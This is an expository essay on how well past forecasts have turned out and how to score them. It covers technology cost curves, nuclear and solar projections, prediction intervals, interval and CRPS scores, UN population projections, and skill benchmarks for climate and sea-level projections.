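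This makes it hard to tell what causes the decline in costs. More production may lower costs through experience, lower costs may lead people to buy more, or research may both lower costs and increase purchases. The cause matters to a government that plans to make a technology cheaper by subsidising purchases. It also matters to a forecaster when production growth slows, because Wright's law then projects a smaller yearly fall in costs, while Moore's law projects the same fall as before.

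### How simple rules did on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in a technology's record, it fitted each rule to only the earlier data and then forecast the later costs. This avoids the tuning problem that weakens many hindcasts.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule based only on annual production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as factory size. William Nordhaus's rule, which combines time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a rule that is too flexible fits chance patterns in the old data.

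Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so the choice of rule made little difference. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017) later also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's. The two laws usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount, so a forecaster who gets the same answer from both learns little more than from one.

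Farmer and Lafond tested a version of Moore's law on 53 technologies and made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. In this model, an unexpected price rise is not expected to reverse itself, so each forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the recent average trend. Apart from a correction for small samples, the squared error should grow in proportion to:

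h + h²/m

Here *h* is the horizon in years and *m* is the number of yearly cost changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which recurs in every year of the projection.

For a twenty-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the sum is 20 + 80 = 100, so most of the expected squared error comes from error in estimating the trend. With 33 yearly changes, the sum is 20 + 12 = 32, and the typical error, which is the square root of the sum, falls by more than 40%. A longer record therefore makes long-range forecasts much more accurate, provided the trend doesn't change.

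Actual errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula implied, but squared errors were about twice as large as it implied because good and bad years tended to come in runs. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, technologies improved slightly more slowly than the rule projected, though few records were long enough to test this.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used probabilistic cost forecasts of this kind to compare three futures for the world's energy system. It concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage, though nobody can score that conclusion yet. It also found that most models combining energy and the economy had underestimated the growth of renewables and overestimated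 their costs, so the IEA's errors were not unusual.

### Expert estimates of cost

Forecasters can also ask specialists what they expect, a method called *expert elicitation*. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts from expert elicitation and from four methods based on Wright's or Moore's law against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts covered six energy technologies and started from various past years. The model-based forecasts were generally closer than the experts', but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology.

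Meng and colleagues think structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces, probably caused this. If so, rules fitted to earlier data could not have predicted the change, and the experts didn't predict it either. Six technologies are too few to establish that models are always more accurate than experts, especially since the same policies affected several of them.

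Wind costs also fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser et al., 2021). In a second survey in 2020, experts expected costs to fall by another 37–49% by 2050, which would make wind about 50% cheaper than they had expected in 2015. Much of this revision came from starting at a lower cost.

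The errors for batteries were even larger. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts, in which the price of battery packs for electric trucks falls to around $100 per kilowatt-hour by 2050. The actual price reached that level in 2024. The paper recommends using a learning curve instead, in which costs fall by 28% each time cumulative production doubles, and projects a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

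That projection depends heavily on how long battery production can keep growing. The paper reports growth of 60% a year. If cumulative production grew that fast until 2050, it would increase about 200,000-fold, and the learning curve would put the price at roughly 30 cents. A price of $27 requires cumulative production to double only about four times. The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but a learning curve can produce almost any price for 2050 unless the forecaster says when growth will slow.

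### Nuclear power and the opposite error

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350 GW. Official forecasts for 2000 were repeatedly lowered over the following decade, just as solar projections were later raised.

Slower growth in energy demand explains part of the error. The last official American forecast before the 1973 oil embargo projected that the country would use nearly twice as much energy in 2000 as it actually did. But even twice as many reactors would have given the world only about 700 GW of nuclear capacity.

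Nuclear costs also rose. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of electricity from American reactors varied widely but generally increased by a factor of two or three. Forecasts of those costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Part of the increase paid for safer plants, so comparing the cost of a unit of electricity in 1970 and 1990 makes the technology's record look worse than it was. The forecasts were still too low, because utilities had to pay the full cost.

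The IEA was still overestimating nuclear power much later. Its 2010 edition projected 470 GW of world nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, 33% more than the actual figure of 353 GW reported by DW. Part of this error came from an event the agency could not have foreseen, the 2011 Fukushima accident, which led Japan to shut down its reactors and Germany to close some of its own. The same edition's solar projection was too low by a factor of almost five.

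Learning curves would not have prevented the nuclear error if forecasters had assumed that reactor costs must fall with experience. Forecasters would also have had to decide whose experience counts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, shows that the same learning rate can produce quite different cost forecasts, depending on whether experience is assumed to spread between regions and versions of a technology. This assumption also matters for reactors, because if every country builds its own type, each has far fewer plants to learn from than the world total.

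### Could anyone have told solar from nuclear?

Solar and nuclear power emerged at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. In 1956 solar cells cost $256 per watt, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, so the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. A planner in the 1950s who judged the two technologies by their current costs would have chosen nuclear power.

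Growth in capacity would not have helped forecasters decide whether to extend a trend either. The IEA would have done better to extend solar's recent growth. But nuclear power was also expanding quickly in the early 1970s, and forecasters who extended that growth predicted thousands of gigawatts. They would have been closer had they expected it to slow.

Costs were a better guide, but only after many years. Yearly changes in the cost of American reactors had a standard deviation of about 22%. With five yearly changes, the estimated trend would have had a standard error of about 10 percentage points a year (22 ÷ √5), too large to distinguish a 5% annual rise from a 5% annual fall. Twenty yearly changes would have reduced the standard error to about 5 points, but nobody in the early 1970s had twenty years of costs for commercial reactors. By the 1990s, the cost records for reactors and solar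 panels were plainly different, and forecasters had less excuse for expecting reactors to be cheap and solar panels to be expensive.

The designs of solar panels and nuclear reactors may have offered an earlier clue to their future costs. Factories make millions of nearly identical solar panels, while builders assemble a reactor on site from many complicated parts and often have to adapt it to local rules. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, and the researchers convert those ratings into a likely range of learning rates. Experts can judge these features more reliably than they can predict future costs.

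Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, and the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging, but they already knew how the three technologies had turned out, and so did the researchers who identified which features go with rapid learning. A 1970s planner could have seen that reactors were more complicated than solar cells. It is much less clear whether the planner would have known how much weight to give this, particularly since Wright first found his learning curve in aircraft, which are also complicated.

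### The technologies that drop out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and gas-fired power plants. They were open about removing them, and did so because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. But they decided which to remove using each technology's full cost record, which a forecaster working partway through that record would not have had.

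Because of the exclusion, their results can't be used to estimate how often a technology that looks promising will keep getting cheaper. The exclusion doesn't necessarily make their rule look more accurate, though. A rule that extends the recent trend would have projected rising nuclear costs once costs had started to rise, and might have done reasonably well.

Selection also happens before researchers begin a test. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of cost and production data with no gaps, and people are more likely to keep such records for products that stay on the market. Suppose twenty new technologies all become cheaper for five years. Ten keep getting cheaper, while the other ten stall and their manufacturers stop making them. Someone who collects long cost records thirty years later will find mostly the successful ten, so the rule that trends continue will seem almost always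 right, even though it would have been right only half the time for a forecaster in year five.

Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held when they removed half of the technologies at random, which shows that no small group of technologies was responsible for the findings. This check can't correct for technologies that never entered the database, because a random half of the database would share any selection bias in the whole.

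The choice of technologies may also explain why the tests found opposite biases. Trend rules were slightly too optimistic at long horizons in Farmer and Lafond's broad collection, which included many chemicals and household goods. They were too pessimistic in Meng and colleagues' study of six energy technologies, several of which had strong government support. A fairer test would fix the list of technologies in the year the forecasts begin and keep scoring all of them, even those no longer made.

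## Whether the stated ranges contained the outcome

The UN's 1995 population projections for 212 countries included low and high versions, as long-range projections usually do. Ten years later, only about 20% of the countries, or about 40, had a population between the two. Readers tend to assume that the outcome will fall within such a range, and anyone who had treated it as an 80% range would have expected about 170 countries inside it.

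### Scenarios and prediction intervals

A *prediction interval* is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. For an 80% interval, the remaining 20% is normally split evenly between outcomes above the range and outcomes below it. High and low scenarios have no such probability attached.

The UN's high and low variants are scenarios. The UN makes them by adding half a child to the total fertility rate in its medium projection, or subtracting half a child from it (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, 2014).

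Changing fertility by half a child per woman makes little difference to a country's population over ten years. In a country with a fertility rate of 2.5 and 20 births a year per 1,000 people, an extra half a child per woman would raise births by 20%, or 4 per 1,000 people a year, so the population would be about 4% larger after a decade. The average error of country projections over ten years was 6.9%, and some of it came from wrong starting counts and unexpected migration, which a change in fertility can't represent.

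Over longer periods, the UN's high and low variants, which set fertility half a child above and below the medium variant, can be too far apart for some countries and too close together for others. *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (Alkema, Raftery and colleagues, 2011) estimated 80% intervals for fertility in 2045–50. The interval was 0.5 children wide for Italy, half the gap between the UN's variants, and about 1.6 children wide for Mozambique. For the world total, the variants are too far apart because they assume that fertility will be higher than expected in every country at once, or lower in every country, when some of the national errors would cancel.

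Energy scenarios have a similar record. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) examined the highest and lowest scenarios from editions of the US *Annual Energy Outlook* published between 2003 and 2014. The range between them contained only 14% of the actual values, on average, across 18 quantities such as oil production and electricity prices. The EIA, which publishes the *Outlook*, intends these scenarios to test how much particular assumptions matter and did not promise that they would contain the outcome. But a company that had used them as the limits of what could happen would have been wrong most of the time.

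### Coverage

The simplest test of prediction intervals is their *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals. If far fewer do, the forecaster was overconfident, and if nearly all do, the intervals were too wide.

It takes many outcomes to judge coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Even if a forecaster's 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated and the outcomes are independent, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten outcomes will fall inside.

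Outcomes are rarely independent, which makes the problem worse. If fertility falls unexpectedly across Africa, many national projections will be wrong together. If the results for 56 countries had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they would contain about as much information as results for five independent countries (56 ÷ (1 + 55 × 0.2) ≈ 4.7). Successive years for one country are also correlated, since a population outside the interval in 2015 will probably be outside it in 2016.

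A forecaster can also get good coverage with useless intervals. Someone who gives absurdly wide intervals for eight of ten countries and absurdly narrow ones for the other two will probably achieve 80% coverage without knowing anything about them. A good scoring rule therefore has to take width into account.

### The interval score

The *interval score* adds a penalty for missing to the width of the interval:

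interval score = width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome misses

Here α is 1 minus the stated probability. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the score. If the outcome falls inside, the score is the interval's width. Lower scores are better.

Two probabilistic forecasts of France's population show how much intervals can differ. One gives an 80% interval of 56.5–82.2 million for 2050, 47 years after its starting date. The other gives 68.1–75.0 million for 2070, 46 years ahead. Suppose that both were intervals for the same quantity in the same year:

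| Outcome | Score of 56.5–82.2 million | Score of 68.1–75.0 million |
|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| 78 million | 25.7 | 6.9 + 10 × 3 = 36.9 |

The narrow interval scores better if it contains the outcome or misses it by less than 1.88 million. If it misses by more, the penalty outweighs the advantage of being narrow.

The factor 2/α rewards forecasters for giving honest intervals. If a forecaster raises the top of an 80% interval by 1 million, the extra width adds 1 to the score regardless of the outcome, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 10 if the outcome is above the new limit. The change is therefore worth making only if the forecaster thinks there is more than a 1 in 10 chance of that. The best place for the upper limit is where that chance is exactly 10%, which is where an honest 80% interval should end. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit.

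### Scoring a whole distribution

The interval score is the same wherever the outcome falls within the interval. The wider French interval scores 25.7 whether the population is 57 million or 70 million, even if the forecaster thought 70 million far more likely.

When the full probability distribution is available, scorers can use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

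F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, and y is the outcome. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 0 for values of z below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards, as in a forecast that had been certain of the right answer. The score measures the gap between the two curves, and lower is better. An equivalent formula is easier to use with simulations:

CRPS = (average distance between the forecast values and the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two random forecast values)

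Suppose a forecaster says that a population is equally likely to be 60 million or 80 million, and it turns out to be 90 million. The two values miss by 30 million and 10 million, or 20 million on average. Two random draws from the forecast are the same half the time and 20 million apart the other half, so they differ by 10 million on average. The CRPS is the average miss minus half that average difference, or 20 − 5 = 15 million. A forecast of just 70 million would score 20 million, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. If the population had turned out to be 70 million, the single number would have scored a perfect 0 and the spread-out forecast 5 million.

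### Published forecasts for France, the Netherlands and Norway

Few people have applied these scores to population forecasts published before the outcome. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (2020), Keilman did so for three countries and knew of no earlier attempt.

He scored forecasts from a research project called Uncertain Population of Europe, which had simulated each country's population 3,000 times from the start of 2003. He also scored older forecasts for two of the countries, an official Dutch one that started in 2000 and gave 67% intervals, and a Norwegian one that started in 1996 and gave 80% intervals.

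The table shows results for total population 15 years after each forecast's starting date, as percentages of the central projection. Keilman published the scores, and the widths and misses can be calculated from them.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Width of interval | Miss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, from 2000 | 67% | 4.9% | none | 4.9% |
| Netherlands, from 2003 | 80% | 5.3% | none | 5.3% |
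| France, from 2003 (starting count corrected) | 80% | 6.9% | none | 6.9% |
| Norway, from 1996 | 80% | about 9% | about 1.4% | 23.1% |
| Norway, from 2003 | 80% | about 6% | about 4.5% | 51.3% |

The Dutch population fell outside both forecasts' intervals for a few years up to 2011 and then moved back inside, so anyone who stopped scoring in 2010 would have reported that both forecasts failed.

#### Norway's immigration

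From about 2005, Norway's population was higher than both forecasts had projected, mainly because many more workers than expected came from the Baltic states and eastern Europe after those countries joined the European Union. The 2003 forecasts were meant to reflect past variation in fertility, mortality and migration, but workers from that region had not previously had open access to Norway.

Keilman concludes that the 2003 forecast for Norway was better than the 1996 one because its intervals were narrower. That conclusion depends on how the forecasts are scored and compared. He relied partly on a modified interval score with a much smaller penalty for outcomes outside the interval, and he compared the two forecasts in the same calendar years, when the older one's horizon was seven years longer. At an equal horizon of 15 years, the older forecast does better on the standard interval score,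 by 23.1% to 51.3%. This comparison is a little unfair to the newer forecast, because its fifteenth year was 2018, after many more years of high immigration than there had been by 2011, the older forecast's fifteenth year.

#### France's starting population

The forecast for France started from a 2003 population of 59.635 million, based on the figures available in 2004. Statisticians have since revised the count to 60.102 million, so the forecast began 467,000 people short, an error of about 0.8%.

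An error of that size matters most in the first few years, when the intervals are narrow. Keilman also used the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ln σ² + (μ − y)²/σ², where μ is the forecast's mean, σ is its standard deviation and y is the outcome. Dividing by σ² heavily penalizes a miss when the forecast was nearly certain. The French forecast scored 49.6 for 2005. Moving the whole interval up by 467,000 people cuts this to 5.2.

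The simulations treated the starting population as a known number. Keilman recommends treating it as uncertain wherever a new census might revise it. That would have widened the intervals from the first year.

The wrong starting count can't explain all of the French result. The CRPS for total population in 2010, as a share of the average simulation, was 4.9% for France, 2.5% for Norway and 0.75% for the Netherlands. A score of 4.9% implies that the outcome was roughly 5% or more away from the centre of the forecast, six times the error in the starting count. Migration data were also unreliable. Statistical corrections raised France's net migration for 2003–2009 from 601,000 to 884,000 people, but that difference is only about 0.5% of the population.

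These results come from three rich countries with unusually good statistics, and the yearly outcomes within each country are closely related. They are therefore better evidence of how prediction intervals fail than of how often they fail.

### How the UN now calculates its ranges

In July 2014 the UN issued its first official probabilistic projections for all countries, according to *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* by Alkema, Gerland and colleagues. The method begins with fertility, which has followed a similar course almost everywhere. It starts high, falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again, and ends near or below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman.

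For the decline in fertility, the model uses a curve that gives the expected five-year fall at each fertility level. UN analysts used to pick one of three ready-made curves for each country. The new method estimates the curve from the country's own history, but that history contains at most 11 or so five-year changes. The model therefore combines them with data from all other countries, an approach called Bayesian hierarchical modelling. A country with a short or erratic record gets a wider range of possible curves. For Mozambique, where the decline was still at an early stage, the model's range for the fastest five-year fall was about 0.3 to 0.8 children per woman.

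Once a country's decline is over, the model assumes that fertility will drift back towards replacement:

next fertility rate = 2.1 + 0.906 × (current rate − 2.1) + random error

Each step is five years, and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.09. For a country at 1.5 children per woman, the expected rate five years later is about 1.56.

The model generates many possible fertility paths for each country, and a similar model does the same for life expectancy. Each pair of paths is then used in an ordinary cohort-component projection. The median result becomes the main projection, and the 10th and 90th percentiles mark the ends of the 80% interval. The random paths cover fertility and life expectancy but not migration, which caused the Norwegian forecasts to fail.

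The 2014 projections gave an 80% chance that the world's population would be between 9.6 and 12.3 billion in 2100. The UN's latest projection, a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, is compatible with that range. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, the 2100 figure will be below the range.

### Tests on withheld data

Nobody can yet score a range for 2100, so researchers tested their models on past data. Alkema and colleagues fitted the fertility model to data up to 1980 and projected the next thirty years, then did the same from 1995. The table shows how many later UN estimates fell inside the 80% intervals and how many fell below.

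| Period | From 1980: inside | From 1980: below | From 1995: inside | From 1995: below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–85 | 78% | 11% | | |
| 1985–90 | 79% | 10% | | |
| 1990–95 | 78% | 14% | | |
| 1995–2000 | 72% | 21% | 77% | 19% |
| 2000–05 | 72% | 21% | 75% | 19% |
| 2005–10 | 78% | 15% | 84% | 11% |

Coverage was close to 80% throughout, but the misses were split unevenly above and below the intervals. About 10% of outcomes should fall below a well-calibrated 80% interval. From 1995 to 2005 about 20% did, because fertility declined further than the model allowed.

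*Bayesian probabilistic population projections for all countries* (Raftery, Li and colleagues, 2012) tested the full population method in a similar way. It used data for 159 countries from 1950 to 1990 to project populations by age and sex up to 2010. Close to 80% of outcomes fell inside the 80% intervals, and close to 95% fell inside the 95% intervals.

These tests are still weaker than scoring a forecast that someone published in 1980, for several reasons.

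As with a hindcast, the researchers knew the outcomes when they designed the model. They assumed that low fertility would recover towards 2.1 children per woman because it had started to do so in 20 countries. Alkema and colleagues note that many of these recoveries had begun only recently, so a forecaster in 1980 would have had little reason to make the same assumption.

The tests also used the UN's later estimates of fertility before 1980, which had been revised for decades and were better than anything available at the time. The fertility test left out countries where fertility had not yet begun to decline. That made sense for checking a model that would be used after every country had started its decline, but a forecaster in 1980 would have had to include those countries, and often could not have known which they were.

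Keilman points out that the outcomes for neighbouring countries are related, so 159 countries provide much less evidence than 159 independent cases would. Coverage near 80% could therefore be partly luck.

### Ranges built from past errors

Forecasters can also build ranges without a new model. They group the errors of their old projections by horizon and put the same spread around the latest projection.

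Errors in past EIA projections of total energy consumption ten years ahead had a standard deviation of about 8%. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations, or about 10% either way. A new projection of 100 units would then have an 80% interval of about 91 to 111. The interval extends slightly further above 100 than below it because the errors are percentages of the outcome, not of the projection.

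The width of a range should depend on the kind of quantity being forecast. Judging by the UN's projections for 1995–2005, a 95% interval for the population of a country of about a billion people runs from the projection divided by 1.11 to the projection multiplied by 1.11. For a country of 100,000 people, the factor is 1.45.

#### US energy

Kaack and colleagues tested four ways of building such ranges for the *Annual Energy Outlook*. The first used past errors unchanged, including any bias. The second shifted them so that the median error was zero. The third fitted a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the past errors, centred on the EIA's projection. The fourth used each quantity's past variation instead of the EIA's errors. They built the ranges on data up to 2002 and scored them with the CRPS on later editions.

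The normal distribution based on past errors was the best of the four methods for 9 of the 18 quantities. For every quantity, the best method was significantly better than the EIA's scenarios.

Using the EIA's past errors unadjusted, which corrects a projection for past bias, worked best for only two quantities, coal production and residential energy use. In most other cases, that correction would have made the projection worse, because the EIA had since started to miss in the other direction or by a different amount. Past errors were a useful guide to the size of future errors, but generally not to their direction.

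#### Finnish fertility

Duerst, Schöley and colleagues made the opposite choice about bias in *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors*. Their model assumes that Finnish women will gradually stop postponing births, which raises the fertility rate. They ran the model from earlier starting dates in Finland, Sweden and Norway and found that it tended to project too many births. They then adjusted 5,000 simulated paths for Finland to match the spread and bias of the past errors.

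This lowered the middle projection for 2070 from 1.56 to 1.44 children per woman. On the test data, the adjusted 80% intervals performed much better:

| | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 47% | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| After adjustment | 75% | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The adjusted intervals contained more outcomes even though they were narrower on average. The original intervals were far too narrow in the early years and then widened too quickly, so the adjustment widened the early ones and narrowed the later ones.

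The test was easier than it looks because its data overlap with the data used for the adjustment. One of the Finnish series used to measure past errors covers 1975–2021, and the Finnish test series covers 1976–2022, so they share 46 of their 47 years. Only Denmark was kept entirely out of the adjustment.

### When past errors mislead

The method assumes that future errors will come from the same distribution as past ones. An event with no precedent in the record breaks that assumption, as the expansion of the European Union did for Norway and shale drilling did for American gas.

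Forecasting methods may also improve, in which case ranges based on past errors would be too wide. Alkema and colleagues defended their narrow intervals on these grounds, arguing that agencies had badly underestimated earlier falls in fertility and that their own model would have done much better. For European countries with low fertility, the model's 80% intervals for 2045–50 averaged about 0.6 children wide, while those of the Uncertain Population of Europe project, which were based on past errors, averaged about 1.7.

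Finland's fertility suggests that the model's intervals were too narrow. The model treated Finland as one of the 20 countries that had completed the fertility decline. For a country starting at 1.8 children per woman, its formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.2 after fifteen years. Finland's rate fell during the 2010s and reached 1.26 in 2023. That figure is for a single year, while the model uses five-year averages. Finland was also picked because its fertility fell sharply, so it can't show that the intervals are too narrow everywhere. But the agencies' old mistake of failing to foresee a fall was evidently still possible with a better model.

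It is harder to tell whether a past bias will continue. Duerst and colleagues expect their model to keep overestimating births, while Kaack and colleagues found that biases in energy projections usually didn't last. The UN also overestimated fertility in most regions, which gives the Finnish adjustment some support. But if Finnish fertility recovers, the adjusted intervals will be too low and the original model will have been closer to the outcome.

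The record of past errors is also shortest at long horizons, where forecasters need it most. Kaack and colleagues had 31 past errors for horizons of up to three years, 19 for twelve years and one for twenty-one years. The 19 twelve-year errors cover heavily overlapping periods, because 31 years of data contain only two separate twelve-year periods.

A forecaster who derives a thirty-year range from a record like this has to guess how errors grow. By Farmer and Lafond's reasoning about technology costs, a standard deviation of 8% at ten years becomes about 14% at thirty if random shocks dominate, and about 24% if error in the estimated trend dominates. The 80% interval would be roughly ±18% in the first case and ±31% in the second, and a few decades of overlapping errors are too little data to tell which is right.

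## How much a good score proves

James Hansen's Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and Hausfather and colleagues still give it a skill score of 0.48. The score is correct because a forecast of no warming would have missed by almost twice as much. But a reader who saw only the score might not guess how far off the projection was.

A good score may prove less than it seems to. The benchmark may have been easy to beat, the projection's errors may have cancelled out, a dozen good scores may all rest on the same outcome, or the failures may be missing from the record. A scorer can check for each of these problems.

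### The choice of benchmark

Suppose a forecaster projects 1.54°C of warming and the world warms by 1°C. The projection misses by 0.54°C, but its skill score depends on what the benchmark projected:

| Benchmark | Warming it projected | Its error | Skill score of the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0°C | 1.00°C | 0.46 |
| 46% of the actual trend | 0.46°C | 0.54°C | 0 |
| 70% of the actual trend | 0.70°C | 0.30°C | −0.8 |

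The question for any real projection is therefore which simple rule a sensible person would have used instead.

#### The dispute over no-change forecasts

Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) argued for a forecast of no change in global temperature in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*. They pointed to 800,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, which show large, irregular swings and no obvious trend. They tested this forecast by using each year's global temperature since 1850 as the prediction for every later year, up to a century ahead. The mean absolute error was 0.18°C at twenty years and 0.24°C at fifty. They argued that errors this small left so little room for improvement that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers.

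They also tested the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03°C of warming a year against this benchmark. They published the ratio of the IPCC's errors to the benchmark's, and subtracting that ratio from 1 gives a skill score:

| Period | Starting year | Temperature record | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2008 | 1991 only | Thermometers | 0.02 |
| 1992–2008 | 1991 only | Satellites | −0.82 |
| 1992–2008 | Each year in turn | Thermometers | 0.16 |
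| 1992–2008 | Each year in turn | Satellites | 0.05 |
| 1851–1975 | Each year in turn | Thermometers | −6.67 |

The last score is the most striking but the least informative, because it tests a conditional projection over a period when the condition did not hold. The IPCC projected warming of 0.03°C a year if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing quickly. Applying that rate from 1851 implies 3°C of warming by 1951, which nobody had projected. Green and colleagues justified the test by noting that industry was already adding greenhouse gases to the air in the nineteenth century, but concentrations were rising far more slowly then than the IPCC expected them to rise after 1990.

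The scores for 1992–2008 come from a fairer test, but they cover only seventeen years. They also depend heavily on the choice of temperature record and starting year. The Pinatubo eruption cooled the world just after 1991, which lowered the score of any warming projection that started from that year.

In RealClimate's *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), climate scientists objected that an earlier version of the argument ignored how the IPCC's projections had already performed. The benchmark forecast has since turned out to be wrong. Green and colleagues stated it as every year for the rest of the century falling within 0.5°C of 2008, but in NASA's record, 2023 and 2024 were both more than 0.5°C warmer than 2008.

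A benchmark that extends the recent trend is harder to dismiss. *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) compared several statistical models of past temperatures with forecasts from one of the UK Hadley Centre's climate models, and the statistical models performed strongly. *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, a later paper by Green and co-authors, reports that all six simple extrapolations it tested were more accurate than the IPCC's projection over the twenty years to 2007. The extrapolations projected an average of 0.007°C of warming a year.

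Ten more years of data reverse that result, at least for the trend. From 1988 to 2017 the world warmed by about 0.020°C a year. The IPCC's rate was 0.010°C too high, and the average extrapolation was 0.013°C too low. The IPCC's rate therefore beat both benchmarks, with a skill score of 0.5 against no change but only about 0.2 against the extrapolations.

#### Extrapolating population

Simple extrapolation would have been about as accurate as the UN's 1958 projection of the world's population in 2000. The population grew by about a fifth during the 1950s, from roughly 2.5 billion to 3 billion. Four more decades of growth at that rate would have produced 6.22 billion people, 0.16 billion too many. The UN's projection was 0.22 billion too high. Its skill score is 0.93 against a forecast of no change, but about −0.4 against a forecast of constant growth.

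The extrapolation was lucky, because growth sped up in the 1960s and slowed later. It is also very sensitive to the starting data. Nobody in 1958 knew the growth rate precisely enough to tell whether the population had grown by 20% or 21% in the 1950s, but with 21% the extrapolation would have given 6.43 billion, and the UN's skill score would have been about +0.4.

Over long periods, official population projections for individual countries clearly beat an assumption of constant growth. This is better evidence of demographers' skill than the result for a single world total.

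A fair benchmark uses only data that were available when the projection came out, and the scorer should choose it before looking at the outcome. Otherwise the scorer can easily find a simple rule that happened to work. Reporting scores against two or three benchmarks also helps, because beating only the weakest is little evidence of skill. In the 1970s, for example, extending the recent temperature trend would have projected cooling, so a forecast of no change was the harder benchmark to beat.

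### Sea level and offsetting errors

In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next thirty years, and satellites measured a rise of about 9 cm. The projected total was only about 1 cm too low, but it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues made this comparison in the journal *Earth's Future*, and Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025) describes their results.

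The sea rises when its water warms and expands, when glaciers and ice sheets lose ice to the ocean, and when people pump up groundwater that eventually reaches the sea. If the ice-sheet contribution was more than 2 cm too low and the total only 1 cm too low, the IPCC must have overestimated the remaining contributions:

| Contribution | Error in the 1996 projection |
|---|---|
| Ice sheets | more than 2 cm too low |
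| Expansion of seawater, other glaciers and water stored on land | about 1 cm too high, or slightly more |
| Total | about 1 cm too low |

The middle row is approximate because it comes from subtracting rounded figures. The errors add up to about 3 cm if their signs are ignored, but two-thirds of that cancels out in the total.

The same report, *IPCC Second Scientific Assessment*, also projected warming that was 28% too slow. Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues, who wrote its sea-level chapter, noted that faster warming would make the sea rise faster. With the right temperatures, they would presumably have projected even more glacier melt and expansion of seawater, and their combined projection for the two was already too high. The warming error therefore probably hid part of the error in the sea-level calculation.

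#### Why the offset may not last

A projection that is 1 cm too low after thirty years could be 6 cm too low after sixty, rather than 2 cm, because the contributions to sea level grow at different rates. This would happen if the underestimate of the ice sheets grew from 2 cm to 8 cm while the overestimate of the other contributions doubled from 1 cm to 2 cm.

Ice sheets could plausibly behave like this. In the mid-1990s, scientists knew little about how warm seawater can destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below. Ice has also flowed from Greenland into the ocean faster than they expected. Stacey Plaisance, who wrote the Tulane announcement, puts Greenland's contribution to sea-level rise over the past thirty years at nearly 2 cm. The sea rose by an average of 4.7 mm a year in 2014–2023, compared with 3.4 mm a year over 1993–2024. The WCRP, an international climate research programme,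 attributes the acceleration partly to faster loss of land ice.

Slangen, Palmer and colleagues (2022) write in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* that researchers can estimate the expansion of seawater relatively well. For Antarctic ice loss over a century or more, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models or probabilities to use. The 1996 projection of total sea-level rise scored well while Antarctic ice loss, the least understood contribution, was still small. That score is weak evidence of how accurate the projection will be in later decades, when Antarctic ice loss could dominate.

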